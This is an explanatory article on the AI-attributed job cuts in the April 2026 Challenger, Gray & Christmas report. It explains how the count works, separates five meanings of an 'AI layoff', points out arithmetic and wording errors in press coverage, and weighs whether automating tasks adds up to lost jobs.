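# Tasks or jobs: judging the AI layoffs in the April 2026 Challenger report

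## What the April 2026 report said and what is in dispute

In news coverage, an "AI layoff" is one that an employer attributes to artificial intelligence. The actual reason may be that software now does the work of the company's clerks, that the company needs the money for computing, or that it has lost customers and would rather talk about technology. In the United States, a private firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counts these explanations every month. Its count for April 2026 intensified a months-old argument about how many of these layoffs AI had really caused.

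Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they dismiss find other work. James E. Challenger founded it in 1966 as the first such firm in the country, by the firm's own account. He started the layoff report in 1993, according to the firm's obituary of him, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019). The report adds up planned job cuts that employers have made public. Employers may make these cuts months later, achieve them through buyouts, or never make them at all, as CME Group (2026) cautioned in its notes on the April figures. Challenger files a cut under "Artificial Intelligence" when the employer gives AI as the reason, so a cut can be AI-attributed even if AI was not the real cause.

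### The April figures

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* for April, published on 7 May 2026, counted 83,387 announced job cuts by US employers, 38% more than in March and 21% fewer than in April 2025. Employers cited AI for 21,490 of them, or 26%. That made AI the leading reason for the second month in a row, well ahead of closings (14,782) and cost-cutting (12,912). Over the first four months of the year, AI came third, with 49,135 cuts, behind market and economic conditions and closings. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported that the AI count for the year had reached 142,393 by the end of November.

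Technology companies announced 33,361 of the April cuts, two in five. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said these companies often cited AI spending, and that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. His firm publishes the figure, so it is notable that he left open whether AI does any of the work.

The next day's official jobs report was less alarming. Employers had added 115,000 jobs in April and unemployment was 4.3%, figures that also appeared in The Independent's *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts* (2026). Total employment can easily grow by that much while employers plan some twenty thousand cuts, so the two reports don't conflict.

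### Three readings from May 2026

Lisa Eadicicco of CNN argued in *AI isn't actually 'taking' your job. Here's what's happening instead* that companies use AI to automate parts of jobs but rarely whole positions. She acknowledged that employers had cut thousands of jobs while they figured out which tasks still needed a person.

A second interpretation is that AI is removing junior and repetitive roles. Swezey (2026), in *AI poised to tilt job market leverage toward older workers*, reported a survey by the consultancy Oliver Wyman in which more than 40% of chief executives planned to cut junior roles within one to two years, while 17% planned to increase their share of the workforce. He relayed the explanation that AI agents, programs that carry out work in several steps without constant direction, can already do tasks that companies used to give to beginners, such as simple coding or assessing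 sales leads.

Others thought firms were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February that some companies were doing this and called it "AI washing", a remark that Rogelberg (2026) returned to in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*. Altman added that some of the displacement was real and that he expected more of it.

These readings are more compatible than their headlines suggest. An employer could automate a third of a junior analyst's work, hire fewer analysts as a result, and in the same week cite AI in the press release for an office closure that had other causes. The dispute is about how much each one contributes, and the Challenger count puts them all under a single heading.

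### Tasks, jobs and ways to shrink a workforce

A task is one piece of work, such as writing a test for a program or drafting a credit memo. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. In task automation, software does some of those tasks and a person still does the rest.

Researchers often describe an occupation by its exposure, a measure of how many of its tasks AI could do or is used for. Exposure does not measure job loss, and an average score can hide differences between tasks. For example, a job might have five equal tasks, each scored from 0 (AI is no help) to 1 (AI can do it all). The average is 0.4 if every task scores 0.4, but also if two tasks score 1 and three score 0. In the second case, software could take over two tasks completely but would not affect the other three.

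For this reason, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) looks at both a job's average exposure and how exposure varies across its tasks. One vacancy in the study has an average of 0.444, above the cut-off of 0.417 for the most exposed quarter. Most of that exposure comes from its reporting and technical tasks, while its dealings with stakeholders remain mostly human work. The study therefore classes it as a job that AI would assist, though someone who saw only the average might have expected the job to disappear soon.

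A layoff is a dismissal for business reasons rather than for anything the worker did. Employers can also shrink their workforce through attrition, where they do not replace people who resign or retire, or a hiring freeze, where they stop filling new or vacated posts. Neither requires dismissing anyone, so AI could considerably reduce the number of people in an occupation while causing few layoffs.

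### Five things an "AI layoff" can mean

Suppose a firm of 100 people sells accounting software and keeps the books for small businesses. If it lays off four employees and cites AI, there are at least five possible explanations.

The simplest is **job replacement**, in which software does enough of a job's tasks that the employer no longer needs a person in it. The firm has four clerks who type clients' invoices into ledgers. A new program reads the invoices, fills in the ledgers and passes unusual cases to an accountant who already works there, so the firm no longer needs any clerks.

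In a **smaller-team cut**, AI lets fewer people do the same work, although it doesn't fully automate any single job. Suppose a firm has twenty programmers. With AI drafting tests and routine code, each finishes in four days what used to take five, so sixteen can do the work of twenty, and four leave. The other sixteen still design, review and repair software. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes managers who have invested heavily in AI, must show a return, and expect it to let smaller teams do the same work. This example assumes the amount of work stays fixed, but if faster programming brought in new customers, the firm might want all twenty programmers.

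A **budget-shift cut** frees money for AI spending, whether or not AI does the work of those who leave. Suppose a firm signs a contract for AI computing at $400,000 a year and lays off four marketing staff who cost it $100,000 each. The firm then does less marketing, because no program takes over their work. Andy Challenger's remark about the money fits this case best. Ma, a business professor who studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies, found that some companies had cut staff before investing, to free up capital.

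An **anticipatory cut** is a layoff based on what the employer expects AI to do later. For example, a firm has twelve people answering customers' questions and a chatbot due next spring. Its director expects the chatbot to handle a third of the questions and lays off four people now, leaving the other eight to do all the work until spring.

This may be common. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) reported from a survey of executives that companies were cutting staff because of what AI might soon do. According to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, a report by the same two researchers put these cuts at thirty times the number that followed from AI in use. That ratio compares 60% with 2%, and the 60% includes cuts that companies had only planned. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not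 Cutting Roles* (Hoque, Davenport and Scade) cites a survey with the same two figures, but there the 2% covers only large cuts and the 60% includes reduced hiring.

The last type is the **relabelled layoff**, which is AI washing in the strict sense. The layoff has another main cause, but the employer presents it as due to AI. For example, the firm's biggest client leaves, and the four bookkeepers who handled that client's accounts have nothing to do. The firm lays them off and issues a press release announcing a reorganisation around AI.

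Some writers use "AI washing" more broadly. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the market research firm Forrester applies it both to layoffs with a different cause and to layoffs made too early in the hope of AI savings. The two are worth separating because an employer that cuts early believes in the technology, though it may be wrong about it, while one that relabels a layoff would have made it even if AI did not exist.

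| Meaning | Does AI do the leavers' work? | Would the firm have cut these jobs without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Job replacement | Yes, nearly all of it | No |
| Smaller-team cut | Partly; colleagues using AI do the rest | No |
| Budget-shift cut | Not necessarily | No, since AI spending created the need for savings |
| Anticipatory cut | Not yet | No |
| Relabelled layoff | No | Yes |

In every version, the firm goes from 100 people to 96, and a tally of stated reasons gains four cuts attributed to AI. Real announcements are harder to classify than the cases in the table because one layoff can have several causes. Arab Times (2026) reported in June that companies rarely cite AI alone and that most also mention a wider restructuring or a weak economy.

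### Why the difference matters

A person who has lost a job has to decide whether to look for the same work elsewhere. The four bookkeepers can, because their firm lost a client and other firms still need bookkeepers. The clerks will find it harder, because a program that replaces them in one office can probably replace them in another. Employers may still want a programmer from the smaller team who works well with AI tools. A job lost to an anticipatory cut may come back. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, according to Hoque and colleagues, although the new jobs may be abroad or pay less. Because this is a forecast, it is a weak reason to turn down other work.

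Investors want to know whether the firm will be more profitable. Job replacement and smaller-team cuts can permanently lower its costs if the software works. A budget-shift cut replaces wages with computing costs, and in the invented example it saves nothing. A relabelled layoff may be a sign of falling sales. Ma found that share prices on average hardly moved when companies announced AI-related layoffs. This is roughly what one would expect if companies describe the good and bad kinds in the same way, though Ma attributes it to hidden costs such as frightened employees. Angelo (2026) reported a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce, and those reductions did not correlate with the return on their AI investment.

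Government-funded retraining makes sense for clerks whose occupation is shrinking, but much less for bookkeepers who lost their jobs because one client left. The federal WARN Act requires employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) points out that the law misses gradual reductions, which the paper's analysis associates with AI agents.

Asking employers directly about AI has not settled much so far. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. After about a year, more than 160 companies had filed and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review (2026). Some may not have been candid. But a firm that cut staff to pay for computing, or because it hoped to use a chatbot later, could argue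 that automation had not yet contributed to the layoffs. California followed with a law signed on 30 September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the law requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology "causes" a mass layoff, so much will depend on how employers interpret that word.

### The order of the checks

A reader who meets a claim that AI has cost some number of jobs can test it in this order:

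1. Find out what the number counts: plans or departures, and whose word for the reason.
2. Ask whether the tasks that AI can do add up to a whole job, or to enough of several jobs that a smaller team could manage.
3. Read what the company said when it announced the cut, and whether it described AI already at work, AI it had to pay for, or AI it was waiting for.
4. Look for another cause, such as lost business or earlier overhiring, that would have led to the same layoff.
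5. See who was cut, and whether those people did the junior or repetitive work that AI handles best.
6. Compare the announcements with employment data, which also pick up the people whom employers never hired.

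## Checking what the Challenger number counts

The figure of 21,490 in the April report counts planned cuts. It doesn't show whether the jobs have been eliminated, whether anyone held them, or whether software now does the work. Tracing an announcement from the employer to Challenger's tables shows why.

### From announcement to number

Challenger can only count cuts it hears about. CME Group, the exchange operator, says in its notes on the report for traders that the figures are based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Those data cannot be the only source, because Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) discusses a cut at a Bronx hospital system for which the firm drew on a trade union's press release and a news article. CME Group also wrongly calls the report "basically a rehash of the weekly jobless claims report". People file jobless claims after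 they have lost work, whereas Challenger counts planned cuts.

Whether the report counts a cut depends more on publicity than on size. The firm's data include the Bronx cut of 12 nurses and one of 39 jobs at a Californian telehealth company. An employer that lets five people go every month and tells nobody will probably never appear, and CME Group warns that the report misses jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period.

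Challenger, Gray & Christmas explains in a note to its tables that employers announce some job cuts as a range or over several years, and that it "records the announced figure". That figure is clear when an employer gives one number, but less so when it gives a range. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which could mean 2,000 to 3,000 cuts for every 10,000 people in that workforce.

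Challenger counts a cut in the month it is announced, even if the job won't end for years. Its November report gave a monthly total of 16,807 cuts for the consumer products industry, the highest since at least 2012, and mentioned the Procter & Gamble plan directly afterward. Some of the people whose jobs are counted in such a total may still be at work in 2029.

According to CME Group, the Challenger count can also include vacancies and posts that an employer had planned but never filled. Suppose a company with 100 employees and ten vacancies announces ten job cuts, then makes them by closing the vacancies. Challenger could record ten job cuts even though the company still has all 100 employees.

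The Challenger number also includes buyouts, in which an employer pays people to resign. Buyouts made up 9,295 of the April cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) has a similar note about workers who will accept early retirement offers. These people do leave, but they chose to, and some were about to retire anyway.

Finally, employers sometimes drop planned cuts, but Challenger doesn't seem to remove those cuts from its older totals. In May the firm published a total of 83,387 for April, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) still gives 83,387 for that month. The AI figures don't seem to have been revised either, since adding each month's count to the previous running total gives exactly the next running total. So the April number is a record of what employers intended in April, unaltered by later events.

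### One reason for each cut

The employer supplies the reason and Challenger decides which heading it belongs under. The June report has 24 headings. These are the largest for the first half of 2026, together with a small one that matters here:

| Heading | Announced cuts, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 101,743 |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 82,115 |
| Closing | 78,570 |
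| Restructuring | 54,661 |
| Contract Loss | 38,755 |
| Cost-Cutting | 34,218 |
| Technological Update (automation) | 1,353 |
| The other 17 headings | 52,189 |
| **Total** | **443,604** |

The headings add up to exactly the number of cuts that employers announced in those six months, and the June column also adds up exactly, to 45,849. If Challenger put a cut with two motives under two headings, the sum would be higher than the number announced, so it must file each job only once. The firm could still split an announcement, with some jobs under "Closing" and the rest under AI.

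Challenger attributes each layoff to one main reason instead of dividing it among several, so the AI figure is sensitive to small judgements. Suppose an employer cuts 1,000 jobs and mentions weak sales, a recent merger and new AI tools. The AI total rises by 1,000 if Challenger decides that AI was the main reason, and doesn't change if it decides on weak sales.

Chemical companies, for example, announced 4,975 cuts from January to April. Andy Challenger said that AI was the main reason they cited, though foreign competition was "also at play". Any cut that Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded under AI is not also counted under competition. In May, the firm reported a sharp rise in cuts due to mergers and bankruptcies, which Andy Challenger took as a sign that companies were repositioning for "an AI-driven economy". If he is right, AI played some part in layoffs that the AI count leaves out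 because they are recorded under mergers and bankruptcies.

The headings also describe different kinds of things. "Market/Economic Conditions" is a cause, "Cost-Cutting" is an aim, "Closing" is what happened to the site, and "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" is how people left. If an employer offers buyouts to save money for AI computing, which the previous section called a budget-shift cut, the cut could reasonably go under buyouts, cost-cutting or AI. Challenger's choice probably depends on which words came first in the employer's press release.

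### AI, automation and "possibly AI"

Challenger keeps a separate heading for "Technological Update (automation)", which accounted for 1,353 cuts in the first half of 2026, against 101,743 for AI. This does not show that AI eliminated 75 times as many jobs as all other technology, because an employer that installs new software in 2026 has good reason to call it AI, and few would now describe a layoff as the result of a technological update.

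In July, Challenger, Gray & Christmas explained a third heading by contrasting two cases. Visa had announced that it would cut 7% of its workforce in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. Challenger considered this case straightforward and listed the cuts under AI.

The other case was Montefiore, the Bronx hospital system. It had cut the jobs of 12 utilization review nurses after adopting software from Datavant. These nurses check whether a patient's care is necessary and meets an insurer's rules. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, but hospital leaders called that misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses this heading when a company gives new technology as the main reason for cuts and only alludes to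 AI.

Both decisions follow from the firm's rule, which depends on how openly an employer talks about AI. That may have little to do with how much work the AI does. The AI total includes the Visa cuts because of a statement about how AI would change work. If the union is right, the nurses are a case of job replacement, with software already doing the work of the people who left, but the total leaves them out.

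Employers have become more open about citing AI for job cuts. Andy Challenger said in July that naming AI could win over investors but put off employees, and that companies had gone from hedging to "aggressively citing it". The firm's figures fit this. *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August*, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' report for September 2025, listed 17,375 cuts under AI for the year so far and a larger number, 20,219, under technological updates that probably included AI. The total for technological updates was still 20,219 at the end of 2025, so the firm added no cuts under that heading after September. In the first eight months of 2026 it added only the 12 nurses.

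Some of the growth in AI-attributed cuts may therefore come from employers naming AI more openly. The AI count for January to November rose by 160% from 2025 to 2026. If the "possibly AI" cuts are included in both years, the rise is about 90%, assuming that Challenger added few of them in autumn 2026. That is still a large increase, but a good part of the headline growth depends on how Challenger sorts cuts between the two headings.

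What gets counted as an AI layoff could change again. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effect on jobs harder to track. The count could then fall only because the wording had changed.

### The April arithmetic

Employers cited AI for 21,490 of the 83,387 job cuts in April, or 25.8%, and gave other reasons for the rest.

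For the year through April, AI's share was 16% (49,135 of 300,749). It ranked third, close behind economic conditions (53,058) and closings (52,187), and by the end of May it led the year-to-date count by about 18,000. In the April report, AI was the leading reason for the month and the third for the year to date, so anyone who quotes either ranking should give the period.

Comparisons with 2025 need more care. Employers announced half as many cuts in the first four months of 2026 as a year earlier, which sounds like a dramatic improvement. But in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's project to shrink the federal government, was cutting federal jobs on a huge scale. The picture is very different without government:

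| January to April | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 602,493 | 300,749 | −50% |
| Government | 282,227 | 11,419 | −96% |
| All other employers | 320,266 | 289,330 | −10% |

The gap lasted for months. Challenger, Gray & Christmas made the same adjustment in its August report and found that job cuts had fallen 15% excluding government and 41% including it. A month later, CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) used a figure that includes government in its headline. The figure is right, but it mostly reflects the end of the federal cuts, so it is of little use to a reader who works for a private company.

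The federal cuts also distort AI's share of the total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 AI-attributed cuts for 2025, or 4.5% of the year's 1,206,374. Without the 293,753 cuts the firm attributed directly to DOGE, the share would have been 6%. A little of the reported jump in AI's share, from under 5% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, therefore comes from the smaller total, though the counts of AI-attributed cuts are not affected.

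April's total was 38% above March's, but Challenger does not seasonally adjust its figures, as CME Group points out, and announcements usually slow down in summer. A rise from March to April or a fall from May to June may therefore be partly seasonal.

### Errors in the coverage

CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) gave the April total as 88,387 instead of 83,387. Readers can catch the error from the article's own figures. It put AI's share at 26%, but the 21,490 cuts attributed to AI would be 24.3% of 88,387.

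CME Group made a similar slip with the figures for October 2025. It printed 31,309 AI-attributed cuts, or 20.3% of that month's 153,074, but 31,309 is 20.5% of that total. Particle.news' *U.S. October Layoff Announcements Hit 22-Year High, Topping 153,000* (2025) gives about 31,039, which is 20.3%, so CME Group evidently swapped two digits. When an article prints a count, a total and a percentage, readers can check in a few seconds whether they agree.

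Errors of wording are more common and do more harm. The CBS News headline calls AI "a top cause of layoffs". The article's first sentence calls it the leading reason companies cite, and the next paragraph calls it "the top driver of layoffs". A reader could come away with any of the three, but only the first sentence describes what Challenger counted.

Like journalists, the firm itself has written as if AI caused the cuts. Its headline for May was that AI "drives" cuts to 97,006, although employers had given other reasons for 60% of them. In its December 2025 report, it wrote that AI had been "responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans, but that figure is the number of jobs, and a single plan may cover thousands of them. The July report likewise has AI cited in "112,713 job cut announcements" over seven months, though this figure also counts jobs.

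Writers also report planned job cuts as if the workers had already left. The headline of Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* adds that employers "axed 97,000 workers in May". Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a story credited to The Hill, says employers shed 75,321 jobs that month. Challenger reported planned cuts. Some of May's may have been vacancies, and some of November's are due by 2030.

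In April, US employers announced plans to cut 83,387 jobs and gave AI as the reason for 21,490 of them.

### The series to November 2026

Challenger began to track AI as a separate reason in 2023. The counts since then are as follows.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 5% |
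| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September 2026 | about 3,950 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October 2026 | about 1,270 | 43,994 | 3% |
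| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

A few of these numbers come from subtraction. The total for 2023 and 2024 is the 71,825 that Challenger had counted by the end of 2025 minus the 2025 figure. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) gives the March figure. Subtracting March and April from the four-month total leaves 12,304, the sum of the January and February figures.

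The September and October counts are estimates. Together they must equal 5,226, the eleven-month total minus the other nine months. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, put November's count at more than 16 times October's. October's count was therefore at most about 1,310, and September's was at least 3,900.

### Reading a trend from one month

The recent trend in AI-attributed cuts was a poor guide to later months. The count rose from under 5,000 in February to almost 39,000 in May, so a reader in early June could reasonably have expected 50,000 by midsummer. Instead, it fell in four of the next five reports, to roughly 1,300 by early November. A reader might then have concluded that the AI layoffs were over, but the November figure was close to April's.

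Such swings are normal for this series. In October 2025 employers cited AI for 31,039 cuts, more than half of that year's total. Two months later they cited it for 142. A few very large announcements can determine whether a month's total is high or low. In August, for example, nearly all of the 4,113 cuts in telecommunications came from one company's restructuring.

The date of an announcement can change the headline even if nothing about AI or the labour market changes. Suppose the April figure included 10,000 AI-attributed cuts from one employer. If that employer had waited until 1 May to announce them, April's AI count would have been 11,490, or 16% of the month's total, and AI would have ranked third among the reasons for job cuts, behind closings and cost-cutting, instead of first.

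AI's share of announced cuts can also rise while the number of cuts attributed to AI falls. In July, AI was the leading reason for the fifth month in a row, with 33% of the cuts, a larger share than in April. But the number of AI-attributed cuts was half of April's. The share was still larger because July had the fewest announced cuts overall in two years.

Longer periods are more reliable. From December 2025 to February 2026, AI accounted for 6% of announced cuts. The share was 31% from March to May, 22% from June to August and 16% from September to November. It rose sharply in spring, then declined gradually but stayed well above the previous winter's level. This pattern is less dramatic than either the May or the October figure would suggest, and it is probably more accurate.

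The autumn fall in AI-attributed cuts has no single obvious explanation. Technology companies had supplied much of the year's total, and in August they announced fewer cuts than in any earlier month of 2026, but that can't account for September. *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷* (李, 2026) reported that technology cuts rebounded by 77% in September, to 10,799, while economic conditions became the leading reason for cuts overall. Even if every AI-attributed cut that month was at a technology company, more than 6,000 technology cuts were counted under other reasons. Either technology companies had become less likely to cite AI, or Challenger had become less likely to record it as the reason.

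Few employers announced layoffs in October, and CME Group (2026) noted that the month's total was the lowest for any October since 2023. The AI count of around 1,300 may therefore mean only that no large employer happened to blame AI that month.

As late as July, Andy Challenger described AI-related cutting as limited outside the technology sector. In November he said that AI "was back in a big way" and that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it as well as technology companies. The totals support this. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons that month, so at least 14,000 of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI, or two in three, must have come from other industries. The same calculation gives no minimum for April, when technology companies announced more cuts for all reasons than were attributed to AI in the whole economy.

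One month of this is weak evidence that AI layoffs have spread through the economy, just as one month of 1,300 was weak evidence that they had stopped. The count may fall back in December, as it did the year before. The November cuts also differ in kind from many of the earlier ones. Andy Challenger said the new companies were tying AI and automation to long-term plans. If a company announces 4,000 cuts over four years, all 4,000 go into one month's figure, although the company will cut an average of about 83 jobs a month. To compare November with May, a reader would first need to know how many of the jobs in each month's figure were due to go within the year.

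## Working out whether automated tasks add up to a lost job

Even a perfect count of the cuts that employers blame on AI would not show whether AI can do the work of the people who leave. The usual reason for doubt is that AI automates tasks, while a layoff eliminates a job. This is true, but it doesn't rule out AI replacing some workers, because an employer can shrink a team while every kind of job still exists.

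### The argument in the CNN article

Eadicicco's article, written the week Challenger published its April report, draws heavily on an interview with Alexis Krivkovich, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey. Krivkovich told her that today's AI and robots can fully automate very few jobs. She said AI could technically automate 57% of work activities, but these were "pieces and parts" of many different jobs.

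Nitin Seth, a co-founder of the consulting firm Incedo, made the same point. He said his firm uses AI to raise clients' productivity by at least 20% to 25%, but that the clients don't reduce staff on the same scale. He said "you can't take one quarter of Lisa, one quarter of Jessica" and a quarter each of two more colleagues and get one person.

The article's example of a changed job is Sujata Sridharan's. She has been a software engineer for about ten years, and now writes some code herself and prompts AI for the rest. She says the job increasingly depends on recognising good code and solving problems. Boris Cherny, who heads the programming tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, thinks "builder" may soon be a better title than "software engineer".

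Most of these people have something to sell. McKinsey, PwC and Incedo advise companies on using AI, and Anthropic and Microsoft, whose survey the article cites, sell it. Companies will buy AI tools more readily if their staff don't fear them. Palsule (2026), who runs a company that sells workforce training software, wrote that month in *I've led companies through every major tech disruption* that "AI is primarily eliminating tasks, not jobs". But commercial interest does not always lead to reassurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned for a year that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

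Sridharan was not selling anything, but she was describing how her own work had changed, not how many engineers a company needs. Nobody in the article gives the size of a team before and after it adopted AI, though Eadicicco mentions layoffs at Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare.

### Where the 57% comes from

The figure comes from *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report by McKinsey's research institute that Krivkovich co-wrote. It estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, with "agents" accounting for 44 percentage points and "robots" for 13. The report uses "agents" for any machine that does non-physical work and "robots" for any that does physical work, whether or not it uses AI. For office layoffs, 44% is therefore the better starting point, though even that includes some software that doesn't use AI.

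Yee and colleagues compared the skill that each kind of work requires with what machines can do, including machines that have only worked in a laboratory. They did not consider whether automation would be cheaper than a person, and they say companies may take decades to adopt it. They say the estimate is "not a forecast of job losses". The 57% estimate is based on experts' more cautious views of the technology, and the higher estimate is 65%.

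Like an average exposure score, the 57% total can hide large differences between jobs. Machines might do 57% of every job, or all of 57% of jobs and none of the others. McKinsey's breakdown by occupation falls between these extremes. About a third of US workers are in occupations that would remain mostly human, such as nursing, while about 40% are in the occupations with the highest potential for automation. The latter are mostly office occupations and include accounting, law and software development.

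So "pieces and parts" describes the workforce as a whole better than it describes software developers, whose jobs may be mostly automatable. Yee and colleagues think AI may eventually automate some of this work fully, with people still needed to guide and check it. The CNN article left out that qualification.

McKinsey advises companies on redesigning how they work, and *Agents, robots, and us* values the opportunity for companies that do so at $2.9 trillion a year by 2030. The report's page for executives also promotes a McKinsey event at which Krivkovich presented the findings. The McKinsey Global Institute says the firm's partners pay for its research and no client commissions it.

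### How many people the work still needs

Suppose N people produce a certain amount of work, and AI then saves a share s of the labour that each unit takes. If output stays the same, the employer needs N(1−s) people. If output also grows by a share g, it needs

N(1−s)(1+g).

Everyone keeps their job if (1−s)(1+g) equals 1, which means that g has to be s/(1−s). When AI saves a quarter of the labour, that is 0.25/0.75, so output has to grow by a third. For a group of 100 people:

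| Labour saved per unit | Staff needed if output is unchanged | Staff needed if output grows 10% | Growth needed to keep all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99 | 11% |
| 25% | 75 | 82.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 11 | 900% |

Modest savings are easy to absorb, since many companies grow by 11% in a couple of years, but large savings are much harder. In May, Amodei suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans responded that lawyers in this position might simply have less legal work to do, so clients would need fewer of them. By the formula, they would all keep their jobs only if people bought ten times as much legal work or the remaining 10% of the job expanded to fill the week.

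Seth's productivity figures need converting into labour savings before they go into the formula. If he means output per person, a 25% rise in productivity saves only 20% of the labour, because four people can now do the work of five. In general, a rise of p in output per person saves p/(1+p) of the labour. To keep all its staff busy, an employer therefore needs output to grow by as much as productivity.

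The saving also has to exclude the time people spend checking the AI's work. If AI takes over tasks that filled 40% of someone's week, but checking the results takes 10% of the week, then s is 30%. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides jobs into carrying out work and judging it, and assumes that people will always do some of the judging. In one of the paper's example occupations, a 10% fall in the need for people to carry out tasks reduces the total labour needed by 7.5%. In another, where judging makes up more of the work, the reduction is 5.7%.

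The formula gives the number of people an employer could do without, but the employer doesn't have to lay anyone off. It could let staff finish earlier, have them do the work more carefully, or wait for some of them to resign.

### When four quarters make one person

Seth's remark is easiest to test with a small office. Suppose a firm has a payroll clerk, a recruiter, a salesperson and a designer, and AI saves each of them a quarter of the week, or one full working week in total. If the firm dismisses the recruiter, three-quarters of the recruiting work remains. The other three each have a quarter of a week free, which is exactly enough time to do it, but Seth is right about this office because they don't know how to recruit.

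Now suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, any of whom can handle any claim, and AI again saves each of them a quarter of the week. If the number of claims stays the same, 75 people can handle them, so the insurer can cut up to 25 posts. Such a cut is consistent with what Krivkovich told CNN, because the remaining handlers still do the same kind of work, minus the parts that software has taken over.

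How an employer organises its work can decide which of these cases applies. A company might have 25 branches, each with its own payroll clerk, recruiter, salesperson and designer, which is also 100 people. While each branch does its own work, the company can't cut any posts. If it moves everyone to head office and pools the work, there is enough payroll work for 18.75 people, so 19 clerks can do it and six posts can go. The same is true of the other three jobs, which makes 24 posts in all. A press release could accurately describe the move as a reorganisation or as AI.

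Large employers, whose layoffs are the most likely to make the news, often have hundreds of people in the same job. If AI saved 5% of the labour in such jobs and output didn't grow, employers with a combined 430,000 people in them would need about 21,500 fewer. That is close to the 21,490 cuts attributed to AI in April. This doesn't show that AI caused those cuts, but it makes the number plausible even if AI doesn't fully automate anyone's job.

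### Which tasks go and which stay

The formula treats every hour of work alike, but a good deal of economics is about which hours machines take over. The standard approach predates the current generation of AI. In a 2019 paper that Gans summarises, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used the term displacement for technology taking over particular tasks that people used to do. New tasks may also appear in which people are better than machines (reinstatement), and cheaper production may increase demand. Displacement raises s in the formula and extra demand raises g, but the formula leaves out the work that new tasks add.

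In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) ask whether the tasks that disappear are the hard or the easy parts of a job. They assume each worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If a computer takes over the easy tasks, everyone left in the job must be good at the hard ones, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

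Two kinds of clerk illustrate this. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of both:

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

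Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost some of their most skilled tasks, such as checking prices against official limits, and kept counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They also found that occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink, so the number of tasks matters as well as their difficulty. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, which is that employers needed a limited amount of bookkeeping and each clerk could now do more of it. In the formula, that would be a high s with a low g.

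The theory's prediction for software depends on which part of the work one thinks was hard. If AI writes the routine code and leaves design and debugging to engineers, companies will want fewer engineers and pay them more. If writing code was the skill that kept other people out, many more people could become Cherny's "builders", for less money. Sridharan's description of her work fits the first case better, though one engineer's account is limited evidence.

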